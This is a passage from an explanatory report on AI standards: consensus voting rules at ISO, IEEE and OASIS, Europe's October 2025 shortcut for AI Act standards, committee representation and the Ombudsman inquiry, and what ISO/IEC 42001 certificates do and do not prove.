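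Suppose 30 participating members vote, 21 in favour and 9 against. The draft passes the first test with 70% in favour. Ten other national bodies also vote, 8 in favour and 2 against. Although 29 countries support the draft, it fails the second test because 11 of the 40 votes, or 27.5%, are negative. If one of the two other bodies that voted against switched to yes, exactly a quarter of the votes would be negative and the draft would pass. If that body abstained instead, the draft would still fail, with 10 negative votes out of 39.

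When only participating members vote, the one-quarter limit is the stricter test. If all 37 participating members that SC 42 had in 2023 voted and nobody else did, ten negative votes would stop a draft. A published ISO/IEC standard has therefore passed a vote in which a fairly small minority could have blocked it, although a country may vote yes without having studied the text closely.

### How IEEE and OASIS compare

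An IEEE project begins with an authorisation that normally lasts up to four years. When the draft is ready, people or organisations sign up to vote on it. No interest category may make up more than a third of the voting group. At least 75% of the group must return ballots, and at least 75% of the yes and no votes must be in favour. The imaginary ISO ballot, with 29 votes out of 40, would fail here too. The drafters must respond to comments and send changes and unresolved objections back to the voters. A separate board checks that they followed the procedure before IEEE publishes the standard.

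The consortium OASIS uses thresholds that resemble ISO's. A technical committee approves a specification if at least two-thirds of its voting members vote for it and no more than a quarter vote against it. Both fractions are of all voting members, so a member who doesn't vote makes approval harder. The committee releases drafts for public review, and outsiders can read its email archive. To turn a specification into an OASIS Standard, the committee also needs at least three statements from organisations that have used it.

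ISO has no general requirement of that kind, so on this point OASIS's procedure provides better evidence that a specification works. But its voters are members who chose to join, and the thresholds don't require that they include hospitals or consumers. Other consortia have quite different rules, so this comparison applies only to OASIS.

### Europe's shortcut of October 2025

In May 2023, before the AI Act was final, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver AI standards by April 2025. A revised request moved the deadline to August 2026, when the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying. By September 2025, the secretariat of JTC 21, the committee doing the work, expected the first standards in the second half of 2026. The secretariat's presentation, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), attributed the difficulties to technical complexity,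 the time needed to reach consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard.

The European Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and also found fault with their level of detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. It later said it was concerned by the delay and urged CEN and CENELEC to act.

Their technical boards first postponed new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, they went further and asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry, without the usual formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that in such cases JTC 21 would address comments from the enquiry in the next version.

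Under the second change, a country could support a draft overall, point out a serious mistake and see the mistake published anyway. The change would also limit consumer groups, trade unions and other recognised outside organisations to commenting at the enquiry, although they may normally comment at the formal vote too, according to CEN-CENELEC (2026).

Leaders of several of the projects asked CEN and CENELEC in writing to restore the consensus process. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that they argued that handing drafts to selected experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that drafters also warned that the faster process was likely to do serious harm. The affected drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, subjects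 on which outsiders might reasonably disagree with the drafting group's choices.

The boards replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary. They said the working groups would still see each draft and make final comments, and the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. CEN and CENELEC also maintained that they had consulted the recognised outside organisations. According to CMS, the boards relied on existing rules to shorten the procedure.

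The boards had a reasonable case for skipping some formal votes, since ISO also omits its final ballot when the enquiry succeeds and the text needs no technical changes. It is harder to justify postponing technical comments to a later version, or moving the drafting from the people who had been negotiating the text to a smaller group of experts. Making final comments gives people less influence than helping to draft the text, particularly when the deadline is close.

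The decision also had consequences outside Europe. ISO and IEC can develop a standard in parallel with CEN and CENELEC, so that one text becomes both international and European. *EU AI standard setters' pause of consensus process has international fallout* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the ISO/IEC AI committee decided against parallel development of two standards needed for the AI Act. The United States and others objected to CEN leading the work. The refusal makes companies more likely to face different European and international requirements on the same subjects. The logging standard, however, continued in parallel under ISO/IEC leadership.

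JTC 21's chair took the experts' concerns into account in a plan for carrying out the changes. At the committee's November meeting in Copenhagen, the Commission supported the boards and largely blamed the delays on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the December issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A new timetable strictly limited the time for resolving comments. Also in November, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until standards and other support were available. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, and it will now take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Much of the urgency behind the October decision had therefore gone within a year.

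The first draft to reach the enquiry was prEN 18286, on quality management systems for companies that provide AI. The working group had agreed its text unanimously on 14 October, the day the boards' meeting began. But the draft failed the enquiry because too few countries voted in favour and they represented too small a share of the population. It received 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The negative result ruled out the shortcut, so the experts revised the draft and scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to settle the remaining disputes.

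National members then held a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The standard passed, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. A buyer can therefore trust the procedure behind EN 18286 as much as that behind an ordinary European standard. The failed enquiry counts in the standard's favour because it shows that the national vote was a real check and that the drafters had to respond to criticism. If slightly more countries had voted yes at the enquiry, the boards' decision would have allowed publication with most of the same comments unresolved.

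The other drafts took longer. In February 2026 the committee was still adjusting the drafts on bias and datasets, which it hoped to send to the Commission by mid-June. In July ILNAS still listed both as under development, along with those on risk management, trustworthiness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The drafting group may have saved time on some of them, but they were already the most delayed, so comparing them with EN 18286 would be unfair. Anyone considering one of these standards after publication should check whether it went through a formal vote and what happened to the comments from its enquiry. Outsiders may find the drafting history hard to trace. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) raised this problem in November.

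### Whether consensus is too slow for AI

EN 18286 appeared 38 months after the Commission's first request, long enough for AI developers to release several generations of models. Schiff criticises this delay. The International Chamber of Commerce concedes that standards work is often slow compared with AI, but replies that it takes time to gather contributions from many parties and build agreement, and that standards can still respond faster than regulation.

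The European case gives this defence some support, because consensus was only one cause of the delay. The committee also lacked experienced drafters, and its instructions changed after the AI Act became final. Removing a vote would not have solved either problem. EN 18286 took about nine months from the start of its enquiry to publication, including the failed vote, the revision and the formal vote. It was still published before the boards' target of the fourth quarter of 2026.

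How much a slow procedure matters depends on what the standard covers. A quality management standard covers responsibilities, records and incident-reporting procedures, which change fairly slowly. A method for testing whether a model resists a particular attack could be useless within months. For such methods, benchmarks or government guidance may be a better first step, with a formal standard later if the method lasts.

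Formal bodies also have faster options that require less agreement. An ISO technical specification, marked "TS", needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote, but does not go through an enquiry among all national bodies. ISO/IEC TS 12791, on unwanted bias, is one example. This shortcut is more transparent than the European one because readers can see from the label that the document has had less scrutiny, whereas a European standard that skipped its formal vote would still carry the usual "EN".

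### What a good procedure can guarantee

A good procedure gives people notice of a standard, lets those entitled to object do so, and requires somebody to consider their objections. It also leaves a record for critics to examine. These protections make it harder for one company to write rules for its competitors, and they often catch mistakes. If a body breaks its own rules, buyers have good reason to distrust its standards unless there is strong independent evidence that they work.

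But following the rules can't make up for what the voters don't know. In 2005, ISO/IEC 18031, a standard for generating random numbers, included a method called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. NIST added the method to its own guidance the following year. Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker can't predict. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen the method's constants could hold a secret key for predicting its output. NIST didn't advise against using the method until 2013, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness deliberately.

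The method had passed through the formal procedures of both organisations. Many AI standards are at least as hard for a national committee to assess as that method was, since its members may be unable to access the models or repeat the tests. For a standard presented as a measure of whether a model is safe, a vote without objections is therefore much weaker evidence than test results that outsiders have reproduced.

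## Checking who took part and who was missing

A committee can follow all its rules and still hear from only a few kinds of people. Most critics start with the membership list, although it rarely shows who is paying each expert to take part.

### Reading a membership list

The right to join a committee is of little use to people who lack the time or money to take part. An expert who worked one day a week on EN 18286, the European quality management standard, from the Commission's first request to publication would have spent about 150 working days on it. Travel costs money too, and some national bodies charge for a seat. Large multinationals can spare the time and money, but experts from charities, small firms and universities struggle to keep contributing effectively, according to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*.

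Attendance records are more informative than a membership list, and the editors' names are more informative still, because someone who edits a draft for two years has far more influence than someone who joins two calls.

In committees organized by country, the participant list can also leave out the experts' employers. A software company with offices in ten countries can put staff forward to ten national committees, and the international list will show ten countries. The European Commission explained in February 2026 that JTC 21's online platform shows only one affiliation for each expert, the national body that appointed them. Anyone who wants to know more has to ask the national bodies. ETUC also refers its newsletter readers to these bodies for details of unfinished standards, which are confidential.

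Consultants are the hardest members to classify by interest, because a consultant's client might be an AI developer, a regulator or nobody. When the Commission hired consultancies to help with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, the tender excluded firms with conflicting interests that could affect their work. Two campaign groups complained that the Commission had not enforced this, according to Euronews (2025). The Commission has rejected conflict-of-interest rules for JTC 21 like those for its own expert groups.

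### Who writes Europe's AI standards

Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published the best-known count in January 2025. It reported that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, while 9%, or about 13 people, came from civil society. Euronews (2025) reports that almost 25% came from US companies, including four people each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon. That percentage appears to be a share of the corporate members, which would make it about 20 people, or one in seven of the whole committee.

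Since the official list doesn't name employers, CEO had to find them elsewhere and decide how to classify each person. It grouped consultancies with companies, which affects the headline figure. That grouping is reasonable if most of the consultants work for AI companies, but less so if many advise hospitals or public agencies.

JTC 21's own figures are different. In March 2025 its task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. The European Commission cited the results when it answered CEO's complaint that large technology companies dominate the committee. It said they show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts.

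Both counts could be right. Some of the people CEO counted as consultants may have described themselves as independent. The membership may also have changed, and some members may not have answered the questionnaire. Outsiders can't tell, because the results are on a platform that requires a login. Combining four groups also hides how many experts come from civil society, so CEO's 9% is more useful for that question.

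Official reports do not supply the missing information. EU law requires the European standards bodies to report each year on how they involve small firms and civil society. CEN gathered much of the data for its 2025 report through an online survey of its national members, the organisations responsible for involving those groups.

Comparable counts for SC 42 and for IEEE's AI projects are hard to find. SC 42 lists its member countries but not their experts' employers. IEEE lists the working group members and voters at the front of each standard, so a reader can look up where they work. That could take a day or two, which is reasonable if a large purchase depends on the standard.

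### Small firms, civil society, unions and poorer countries

EU law gives a special status to four organisations that represent groups with little presence on committees. The European Commission describes what each does in JTC 21:

- Small Business Standards, for small firms, leads the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment.
- ANEC, for consumers, has experts in every working group.
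- ETUC, for trade unions, chairs the inclusiveness task group and joins technical discussions in several others.
- ECOS, for environmental groups, seems to follow the work without taking an active part in technical discussions.

These groups therefore have more access than CEO's 9% might suggest. Small Business Standards has a prominent role, but the leader of a working group is supposed to seek agreement rather than argue for one side. Small Business Standards also represents small businesses of every kind, so its presence doesn't show that any AI start-up took part. ECOS mostly observes, so a buyer shouldn't assume that an environmental group has scrutinised what a standard requires on energy use.

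Lower-income countries are mostly absent from international work on AI standards. A few African countries are full participants in SC 42, but of the about 170 countries with ISO members, roughly 110 had no role in the committee in 2023. Their national bodies can still vote on a draft at the enquiry stage, but by then the experts have settled most of the text.

This affects European groups too, because JTC 21 can adopt SC 42's standards. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* warns that this may further reduce the influence of weaker European participants. For example, a consumer group that takes part in JTC 21 may have had no say when SC 42, the global committee, wrote the standard.

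### How to tell capture from industry presence

A high proportion of company employees on a committee creates an opportunity for capture but doesn't show that capture has happened. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as regulation that an industry has, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turned away from the public interest and towards its own. Critics often use the word more loosely than political scientists do, and call a committee captured because it is full of company staff.

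To show capture, a critic needs to connect access to results. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) attempts this for a different subject, the EU's cuts to its rules on corporate sustainability. It compares key legislators' meeting records with the positions companies lobbied for and with the law that followed. Even with this material, it refers mostly to the *risk* of capture, since a legislator may agree with a lobbyist for independent reasons.

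For a standard, the equivalent records are the successive drafts, the comments on them and the list of who employs each commenter. Suppose a draft requires an outside laboratory to test hiring software for bias. Three companies that sell such software ask to add the words "where the provider considers it appropriate", and the next draft includes them. Equality bodies object, and the editor, who works for one of the three companies, rejects the objection without giving a technical reason. The case for capture is strong if the same thing happens with several other requirements, but much weaker if the editor shows that no laboratory can yet perform the test reliably.

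Counting members can also miss capture by a small group. The NSA promoted the flawed random-number method in ISO/IEC 18031 without needing a majority on any committee. It had expertise that most other committee members lacked.

The public evidence shows that industry is strongly represented in JTC 21, but not that it has captured the committee. EN 18286 failed its first national vote after the working group had agreed on it unanimously, which suggests that the drafters couldn't impose their text. Outsiders still can't rule out capture, because the comments and minutes that might reveal it are confidential. Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint to the European Ombudsman was largely about this secrecy.

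### The European Ombudsman's inquiry

Before publishing its count, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission whether such a closed process allowed for democratic control. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle of standardisation and noted that it is part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct, which participants are reminded of at every meeting. The same code restricts what participants can tell outsiders. Without consent, they may not identify other participants or their employers when using information that isn't in the official minutes.

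In July 2025, CEO complained to the Ombudsman about the Commission's supervision of CEN and CENELEC. The complaint was directed at the Commission because the Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. CEO argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2016, and that the people who write law should work in the open. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to declare their interests and clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the representation of societal interests.

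The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. She sent the European Commission a list of questions and asked to inspect its documents. The Commission replied in February 2026 with four main arguments.

The Commission accepted that it must monitor the work closely and check each standard before giving it legal effect. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and CEN and CENELEC have to report every six months on matters including who takes part. But the Commission can't dictate a standard's technical content.

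It said it had no official statistics or documents showing whom the experts worked for. This is a weak answer, because the institution considers inclusiveness a priority and could ask CEN and CENELEC to collect the information.

On minutes and drafts, the Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. No AI standard had reached that point, so the Commission said the Court's 2024 ruling on public access to harmonised standards did not cover the preparatory documents. It also said that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The commercial argument has some force for drafts, because the two organisations' members sell the finished texts. It hardly seems to apply to a list of employers, which is no substitute for a standard.

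Finally, the Commission refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude AI companies. This is a good reason not to ban people with conflicts, but CEO had asked for consultants to disclose their interests, which would not require anyone to leave.

In April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitored the work and tried to make it inclusive, but that important questions about transparency remained. The letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand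 more openness and how it would handle requests for such documents.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration. The European Ombudsman's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), accepts that the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions for doing so.

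The European Ombudsman found that the Commission had acted properly, but asked it to do more. The announcement two days later gave more prominence to the request. In its headline, the Ombudsman said that it had asked the Commission to enhance transparency, so a reader who saw only the headline might think that CEO had won. The Ombudsman's suggestions aren't binding, and a decision about the Commission's conduct doesn't settle whether companies dominate JTC 21.

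### Expertise, breadth and speed

The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical people, many of whom work in industry. It added that companies are the main users of the standards, so it is reasonable for them to take an active part.

Engineers from AI companies know which tests work and which requirements no product could meet, which is a good reason to include them on a standards committee. It is a weaker reason to let them decide how many wrongly rejected job applicants are acceptable, because building the software gives them no special knowledge of that. "Industry" also includes hospitals, banks and small developers that buy AI from larger companies, and they may want stricter requirements than their suppliers do. A committee with many company employees is less worrying if they come from both buyers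 and suppliers.

Adding members can slow a committee down, especially if they have never drafted a standard, as is the case for many of JTC 21's experts. The accelerated drafting of October 2025 relied on a small group instead. But leaving people out doesn't always save time, because they may object later and force a revision.

Governments face the same choice when they decide which countries to work with. Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024) compares three groupings by responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise: the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety in 2024, those countries plus China, and a group open to all countries. A small group of countries with well-staffed institutes can respond quickly to a new risk, but its decisions may affect countries that had no say in them. A global group has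 a better claim to speak for everyone, but many of its members will lack technical staff and it will take longer to agree.

Fort suggests using all three at once, with the AI safety institutes (government bodies that study advanced models) keeping the work consistent. A standards body could do something similar, with a few specialists developing a test and a broader committee deciding what score is good enough. The committee would need time and technical advice of its own, or it would probably approve whatever the specialists recommended.

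### What could correct an imbalance

The European Commission already funds some groups to take part, with average yearly grants of about €1.65 million to Small Business Standards, €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC. The Commission's own evaluation found that the grants cover most of the groups' costs. But the money is for standards work in every field, from toys to machinery, so only part of it goes to AI. The same evaluation found that the groups still struggle with long projects, a shortage of skills and the way standards bodies are governed. A trade union can use the funding to send an expert to meetings, but it still has no vote.

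Publishing affiliations would cost much less and have the fewest drawbacks of the remedies. IEEE already requires participants to disclose their affiliations, including anyone who financially supports their participation, so a consultant has to name the client paying for the work. If privacy is a concern, CEN and CENELEC could publish the number of experts from each employer in each working group without naming anyone. This wouldn't change who attends, but it would show buyers and journalists where to look more closely.

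Balance rules, such as those of IEEE and ANSI, limit how many members can come from each interest category. They are useful only if members are categorized accurately, and a consultant for an AI company might register as a neutral expert. The rules also don't recruit missing groups. A committee may wait a long time for a patients' representative who understands machine learning, so balance rules work best together with funding and training.

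Voting limits are meant to stop a few large companies from outvoting everyone else. In 2022 the EU changed its law so that only national standards bodies can take the main decisions on standards that the Commission has requested. This mostly affected ETSI, where companies vote directly and larger ones have more votes. The change makes it harder for a group of multinationals to control a European vote, but the same companies can still send staff to the national committees that instruct the voters. Anyone relying on this protection should check who sits on the national committees of a few large countries.

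The EU may soon change its rules again, as the Commission proposed a law in October 2026 to replace the 2012 regulation on standardisation. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the proposals are meant to speed up standardisation and give smaller companies more representation. These aims may conflict if small firms get more seats but less time to read each draft.

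Another approach is to give committees fewer political questions to answer. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes that EU law not use standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. It also calls for laws with enough substance to leave standards bodies little discretion. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that the Commission write its own specifications where harmonised standards don't address safety and fundamental rights, and that a public benchmarking institute take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to write such specifications for the AI Act, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

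## Checking whether a standard is used and what its certificates prove

A well-run committee can still produce a standard that nobody follows, and it is often hard to find out whether anyone does. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid*, observed that the AI Standards Hub's database held almost 300 AI standards, but that it was hard to tell how widely the industry had adopted them. Reliable figures are still scarce, and many of the available figures come from businesses with something to sell.

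### Ranking the evidence of use

The table runs from the weakest kind of evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads and endorsements | People are interested | Machines account for many downloads, and an endorsement costs nothing |
| Claims of alignment | The company knows the standard | The company picks the parts it likes, and nobody checks |
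| Self-declared conformity | The company accepts responsibility for meeting every requirement | The company judges its own evidence |
| Accredited certification | A competent outsider has checked | The certificate may cover a different office, activity or product |
| Contract requirements | Suppliers lose business if they don't comply | Buyers may copy the clause from a template and never enforce it |
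| Citation in law | A public authority relies on the standard | The law may be too new to have changed anything, or may allow other ways to comply |

Evidence is usually stronger when it is harder to fake. A company can easily announce that it is "aligned with" a standard, a phrase so vague that a customer could hardly prove it false. Model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish about their models, have the same weakness. Gupta points out that Meta disclosed the training data in the card for its first LLaMA model but not in the one for Llama 2, so two models can both have model cards that offer very different information.

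A self-declaration is more specific, and a company that signs a false one risks a lawsuit. A certificate from an unaccredited certifier ranks somewhere between a self-declaration and an accredited certificate, depending on the certifier.

Contracts and laws are the strongest evidence that a standard is used, because they require companies to use it regardless of its quality. But a contract that asks only for "alignment" with the standard adds almost nothing to the supplier's own claim.

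Any claim to be certified against ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, or ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing an AI system's impact, is false. Both standards contain only guidance, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that nobody can get a certificate for either.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* describes an AI management system as the connected parts of an organisation that set its policies and objectives for AI, together with the processes for achieving them.

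To meet the standard, an organisation first decides which activities its management system will cover and whether it develops, supplies or uses the AI involved. Senior managers adopt a policy and assign responsibilities. Staff then assess the risks, including how the AI could affect individuals, groups and society. They choose controls, starting from a list of 38 in the standard's annex, and record which ones apply. The organisation then monitors the results, audits itself and corrects any problems. *LAAF* (2026) notes that ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for information security, has the same structure, which makes it easy to run the two together.

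An outside certifier audits mainly documents and readiness in the first stage and actual practice in the second. *Cyber security e AI* (Savini, 2026) lists the problems that the certifier DNV finds most often. In the first stage, companies tend to have copied their approach from ISO/IEC 27001 and listed threats to their own information, when they should have started from their objectives for AI. Some also lack an adequate process for assessing impact. In the second stage, companies struggle to connect risks to each phase of an AI system's life and to choose metrics for validating the system.

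A competent audit therefore checks more than whether the paperwork exists. But it covers only how a company manages its AI, and the standard doesn't define unacceptable risk. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), that definition has to come from context, contracts or the law.

Suppose two companies sell fraud-detection software to banks. One tolerates wrongly freezing one account in 10,000, and the other tolerates one in 100. Both could earn the certificate if they assessed the consequences, made somebody responsible for approving the limit and checked that the software stayed within it.

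Savini tells companies that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not certify a product or service. To put a mark of conformity on an AI product, a company needs a separate product scheme, although ISO allows the assessor to reuse the certificate to avoid duplicate tests. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that the certificate does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act either.

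Good management may still make systems safer, and the closest evidence comes from information security. Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, found 1,207 vulnerabilities in companies' web services, according to Prima Pagina News. Companies with ISO/IEC 27001 security certificates had 524 of them, and companies certified only to ISO 9001, the general quality standard, had 683. If the two groups were the same size, the companies with security certificates had 23% fewer. The difference is modest, and companies that pay for a security certificate may have been more careful to begin with. Accredia also has an interest in showing that certification works.

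### How ISO/IEC 42006 governs the certifiers

Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Accreditation bodies can check a certifier against both. India's accreditation body, NABCB, has merged them into a single checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Japan adopted ISO/IEC 42006 as a national standard, *JIS Q 42006:2026* (JSA, 2026), in August 2026.

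The new standard requires every member of an audit team to be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems and auditing, and the team as a whole to understand the particular technology the client uses. If the client's AI appears to have seriously harmed people, the auditors must be able to trace the problem to the relevant part of the management system. Whoever reviews the audit and decides on the certificate needs the same knowledge.

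Other rules deal with conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not do their internal audits, even under another name. The general standard also requires anyone who has advised a client to wait two years before helping to certify it. Certifiers can still teach public courses and check whether a client is ready for an audit.

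A certifier also needs insurance or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. This covers damage that results when a certified client breaks the standard's organisational requirements. ISO (2025) specifies in the final draft that it isn't product liability cover.

None of this removes the most basic conflict of interest, which is that the client chooses and pays the certifier. The rules also have little effect on a certifier that doesn't want accreditation. ISO/IEC 42006 appeared 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so the earliest certificates predate it.

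### How to read a certificate

A buyer should ask for the vendor's certificate rather than rely on a logo on its website, and should check that the certificate names the company that will sign the contract. When KPMG (2025) announced that KPMG International had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification, its member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States already had their own. A client of a KPMG firm in another country couldn't rely on any of these certificates.

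A certificate's scope matters just as much. Auditdata, a software company in Copenhagen, received a certificate in April that covers its use of AI to support the development, operation and improvement of its products, and its use of AI in consulting and internal processes (Auditdata, 2026). The scope doesn't mention supplying AI to customers, so someone buying an AI feature couldn't assume that the auditors had looked at it. The certificate's wording also rules out using it to label products.

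Auditdata's certificate also gives the version and date of its Statement of Applicability, the company's record of which controls it applies. Buyers should ask to see that version, because it shows which controls the company left out. They should also check dates. Certificates typically last three years, with yearly audits in between, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*. Auditdata's first yearly audit is due by 9 April 2027, and anyone who buys after that should ask whether it took place.

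Accreditation applies to one standard at a time. Bureau Veritas's Italian branch was already accredited for other standards when Accredia's *Delibera del Comitato Settoriale di Accreditamento Certificazione e Ispezione* (2026) added ISO/IEC 42001 in July 2026. A certifier with years of accredited work on information security may therefore have no accreditation for AI. A certifier that has only applied isn't accredited either. ANAB, an American accreditation body, publishes a list of applicants, so a certifier could truthfully say it was on ANAB's list without having passed an assessment. The safest check is to look up the certifier on the accreditation body's website and then ask the certifier whether the certificate is still valid.

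Some certificates belong to individuals rather than organizations. TRECCERT, for example, certifies people as lead implementers and lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001. A vendor that advertises "certified ISO 42001 experts" may have trained two employees without ever being audited itself.

In November 2025 BSI described the AI certification market as increasingly crowded. BSI benefits from saying so because it is an accredited certifier, but buyers do need a way to tell certifiers apart.

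### How many organisations hold certificates

There is no official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) estimates that about 350 organisations held one in mid-2026, citing unnamed industry compilations. NovelVista sells training for the standard, so it has an interest in making the subject look important. Even so, the estimate could be too low, since companies that don't advertise their certificates are hard to count. Savini gives a firmer number, reporting that DNV had issued 46 certificates worldwide by 23 June 2026. If NovelVista's estimate is right, DNV accounts for about one in eight certificates.

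Either way, ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are still rare. Global STD (2025), summarising ISO's annual survey, reports 96,709 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates in 2024, about 280 times NovelVista's estimate for ISO/IEC 42001. The comparison is a little unfair because ISO/IEC 27001 has existed since 2005, while accredited certification for ISO/IEC 42001 began only in 2024–2025.

The ISO survey covered 16 standards in 2024, but ISO/IEC 42001 was not one of them. Including it would help, though the survey has weaknesses. According to IAF (2021), it counts only certificates from certifiers accredited by members of the International Accreditation Forum. Some important certifiers don't take part, and Mesopartner lists gaps for 2019 in Japan, Britain and the United States, among other countries. Some certifiers had confused certificates with sites, so a company with one certificate and 20 offices might be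 counted once or 20 times. ISO began asking for the two numbers separately in 2018. An increase from one year to the next may therefore partly reflect a change in reporting.

The International Federation of Standards Users (IFAN) received 861 responses to its 2025 survey of standards users, mostly from Europe and from small and medium-sized firms. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* reports that users adopt standards mainly for quality and safety, and that regulation and suppliers' requirements drive much of the everyday use. The survey can't show what share of AI companies follow ISO/IEC 42001, because it covers standards in general and people who answer a questionnaire on standards probably use them more than most.

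Precise numbers with no stated source deserve suspicion. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) gives an exact number of countries with IEEE-certified organisations and exact percentages for cloud providers and carmakers. The same passage ends with "Let me know if you need adjustments to specific sections", which looks like a chatbot's closing line left in by mistake, so the figures can't be relied on without another source.

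### From 200 vendors to ten

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital group wants software that transcribes consultations. It finds 200 vendors that claim alignment with ISO/IEC 42001 and asks each for proof.

| Check | Vendors that pass | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims alignment | 200 | 100% |
| Holds a certificate | 40 | 20% |
| The certifier is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 | 25 | 12.5% |
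| The scope includes work on the transcription software | 10 | 5% |

A market report could truthfully say that all 200 vendors align themselves with the standard, but most of them have no certificate to show the hospital. Another 15 have certificates from certifiers that no accreditation body has examined for this standard. A further 15 have certificates from properly accredited certifiers, but the audits covered a different system, such as a chatbot for the vendor's own staff.

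The 5% is the share of vendors with a certificate, not the share with safe products, and some of the other 190 may have better software. The certificates give the hospital some assurance that these ten vendors have somebody responsible for dealing with errors such as mishearing the name of a drug. They don't show how often the software makes such errors, so the hospital would still have to test that.

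### How the Model Context Protocol spread

MCP, the common format through which AI agents use outside tools, became widespread without certificates or a formal standards process. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* attributes its rapid growth partly to its openness from the start. Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation 13 months after its release. By then, according to the project's own announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2025), it had more than 97 million monthly downloads of its software development kits and 10,000 active servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Anthropic's Claude all supported it.

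The support from rivals is the best evidence here, because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had to build a competitor's format into their own products. The download count is the weakest, since a developer's automated systems may fetch the same kit every time they test a program. The 97 million downloads could therefore come from far fewer people. Publications also repeat old download figures as if they were new. S5 Labs (2026) presented 97 million as a milestone that MCP passed in March 2026, although the project had published the same number three months earlier.

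The Linux Foundation (2025) announced that the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, started with two other projects: Block's goose, a framework for building agents, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md. Several technology companies joined as platinum members, the top tier, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025).

A company that depends on MCP benefits from the move mainly because a single competitor no longer owns the protocol. This matters more as the protocol spreads, because switching becomes harder. But the wider community still can't remove MCP's leaders.

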